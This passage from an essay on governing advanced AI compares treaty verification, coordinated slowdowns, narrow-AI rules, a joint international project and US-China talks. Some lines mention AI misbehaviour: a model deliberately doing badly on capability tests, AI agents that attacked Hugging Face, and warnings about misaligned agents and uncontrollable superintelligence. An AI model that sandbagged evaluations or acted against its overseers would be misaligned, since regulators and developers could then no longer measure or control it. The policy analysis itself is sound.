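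|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Registers kept from the factory onward | Smuggling, or sales made before the register began |
| Large data centers | Satellite images, power use and heat | The state spreads its chips over many small sites |
| A large training run | Records of what monitored chips are computing | Developers split the run up or disguise it as ordinary use |
| A better algorithm | Spies, informants and interviews with researchers | A few people can develop it in an ordinary office |
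| A copy of a finished model | Informants | It is only a computer file |

Even a small gap in the register could matter. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips, each as fast as an H100, and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 100,000 could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, around 350 times MIRI's limit. If they were all in one place, they would draw more than 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. They would be much harder to find if they were spread over 100 sites, but training would be slower and more complicated.

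A limit on computing also becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, after three years developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what once took eight times as many. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some research, but research is much harder to check. ControlAI's draft relies partly on informants, who could report violations anonymously and would be immune from prosecution if they had acted in good faith.

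Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford University concluded in 2025 that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, although some would take a lot of preparation. If so, governments that might want a treaty later have a reason to fund that preparation now.

Miotti suggests using the West's control over the supply of chips to verify an agreement. That control could help punish a country for cheating, since the West could stop selling it chips. But it wouldn't reveal what the country was doing with the chips it already had.

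Arms control has worked best where cheating was easy to see. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. None of them has openly broken that promise, and each could detect the others' explosions from far away. They also gave up fairly little, because they could keep testing underground. The arms race continued after the agreement.

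The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. The program was hard to detect partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

A ban on huge training runs would be more like the nuclear test ban, because other states could look for the data centers. Compliance with a ban on AI research would be harder to check, as it is with the Biological Weapons Convention. Both treaties restricted activities that made no money, whereas either AI ban would require companies to give up enormous revenues.

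A treaty doesn't need perfect verification. In the earlier model of two rival states, each needs less confidence in the other when both believe AGI is more dangerous, so they can tolerate more gaps in the inspections.

### A coordinated slowdown

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to help with "pacing the frontier". Dario Amodei took up the phrase two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

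The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan in which each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

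Competing companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Lawyers take the antitrust risk seriously enough to publish advice on it, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

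In November Amodei proposed that some of these limits become law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals, which include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. If each model can be developed only by using the previous one, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked. The wait would matter most if AI could produce a better successor within days. But it wouldn't limit how much more capable each generation could be. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also thinks the waiting periods are too short.

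Miotti objects that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That would be true only if researchers learned nothing useful in the extra time. By the earlier timing rule, which counts only people now alive, a year's delay at a 50 per cent risk is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just 0.4 percentage points. His objection is stronger if he means that a slowdown still ends with AGI being built. Suppose two more years of research halved the risk from 50 to 25 per cent. On the earlier values, the break-even risk is 10 per cent, so building would still be a mistake, but a company that had agreed only to slow down would build anyway.

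To prevent this, Amodei's plan needs a rule that stops development when a model is too dangerous, and he proposes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before going further. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, reply that nobody knows how to measure a model's future dangers reliably. They fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

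Other critics doubt that the companies would accept real limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, told reporters that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since called for laws that bind his own company, and Congress could test whether he is sincere by writing such a law.

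The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Dario Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, his main objection to a pause is that getting China to agree would be difficult, and better verification might change his mind. If he wouldn't, his support for slowing down rests on the belief that developers can make AI safe, and thezvi says Amodei never explains that belief.

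By December 2026 the slowdown was still voluntary. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, and six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that recommends similar steps. thezvi complains that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Narrower AI

Miotti wants to ban superintelligence but allow other AI development for science, defense and business. People would lose much less from a ban if narrower systems could provide most of what they hope to get from AGI. Suppose these systems raised the value of a world without AGI from 90 to 97. AGI could then add only 3 points, and the break-even risk would fall from 10 to 3 per cent.

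The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these, but not in all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable in a single field. A self-driving car also acts on its own, but it can only drive. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but does little without instructions.

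Developers can easily make a chatbot more autonomous by giving the same model access to a computer and letting it choose its next steps. Agents of this kind attacked Hugging Face in July. So the rules would have to restrict how people use general models as well as how companies train them.

The bills and the draft treaty use different criteria for which AI to forbid. MIRI would limit computing, which is fairly easy to measure, but the limit could forbid a large, harmless model and permit a small, dangerous one. ControlAI's draft focuses on dangerous skills, which are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, especially if a model can deliberately do badly on a test. Sanders and Casar compare AI with people, which leaves courts to decide how many tasks make a "broad range". A government could use computing to decide which projects to inspect and skills to decide which to stop.

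It would also have to watch for narrow systems that speed up the development of general ones. An AI that can only design chips or improve training methods might be harmless in itself and still bring AGI closer. This is a good reason for the British draft to ban automated AI research separately.

Companies would press for exceptions because one general model can replace many specialized products, and armed forces would want systems that are both general and autonomous. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called instead for technology that gives people more autonomy, but he didn't propose a ban. Miotti says ControlAI has shown a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties,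 but neither Britain nor the United States has yet written the distinction between general and narrow AI into law.

### A joint international project

Governments could also build AGI together, share its benefits and forbid anyone else to build it. Miotti and two co-authors proposed this in 2023, calling it the Multinational AGI Consortium. The members would have less reason to hurry, since they would not be competing with each other to build AGI first.

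The United States made a similar proposal for nuclear energy in 1946. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had the only bombs. A joint AGI project could fail for the same reason if China had to open its laboratories before the United States shared its best models.

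A joint project would still be building AGI, so it makes sense only if it is much safer than a race. Suppose, as before, that extinction is worth −90 to each of two states and a world without AGI is worth 0, and that a safe joint AGI is worth 10 to each. At a 50 per cent risk of extinction, the project is worth −40 to each state, which is slightly better than the −45 they would expect from a race but far worse than the 0 from a moratorium. The project would be better than a moratorium only if the risk were below 10 per cent.

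Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous should therefore want a moratorium first, and a joint project only after research has lowered the risk. The project would need much the same inspections as a moratorium, because each member would want to know that the others had no secret project. Members would also have to share sensitive technology and agree on who could give the AGI orders, since whoever did could become more powerful than any government today.

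Washington and Beijing don't seem close to such a project. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of their new AI talks before his trip to China in November. Those aims include sharing good ways to test advanced models, but not building models together.

### Spending a lead on safety

A state that is ahead could use its lead to make its AGI safer, without anyone else's agreement. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner favor this idea, and Amodei's plan partly depends on it, because he wants American companies to slow down while export controls hold China back.

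The lead has to be long enough for safety research to reduce the risk. In the most hopeful stage of Bostrom's scenarios, just after AGI exists, a pause of 3.6 months removes about 30 per cent of the risk. A government facing a 10 per cent risk could reduce it to 7 per cent in that time, below the 10 per cent limit in the earlier example. One facing a 50 per cent risk would still be at 35 per cent when its lead ran out, and would then have to choose between launching a very dangerous system and letting its rival go first.

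The government also has to know how long its lead is. thezvi thinks the United States is further ahead of China than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the technology much further if the Americans stopped. But Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing finished models from American companies. If so, the United States may have almost no lead, and it would have to improve security before pausing. American sales of H200 chips to China could shorten the lead further.

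This option requires the least from other countries, so a state could start immediately. So far only companies have started, and on a small scale, as with Anthropic's six-week delay.

### What governments have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). Mint lists the dialogue's other aims as preventing misunderstandings, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. None of these would stop either country from building AGI, but a warning channel could help to prevent a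 war if one government mistook an accident for an attack.

The two leaders went slightly further when they met in China in November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

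The Trump administration is less united on stopping than the president's speeches suggest. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The government has so far put little money behind such warnings. Its center for AI standards receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

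Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was at a tipping point and that humans must always keep control of it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out what he wants other countries to agree to: AI that does what people want and that they can stop, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. Taken literally, his principle of human control would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence until they knew how to control it. Sobel's bill would make that law, but Burnham's government declined to support it in September.

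Burnham hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, misaligned AI agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the compact could come too late to prevent such damage.
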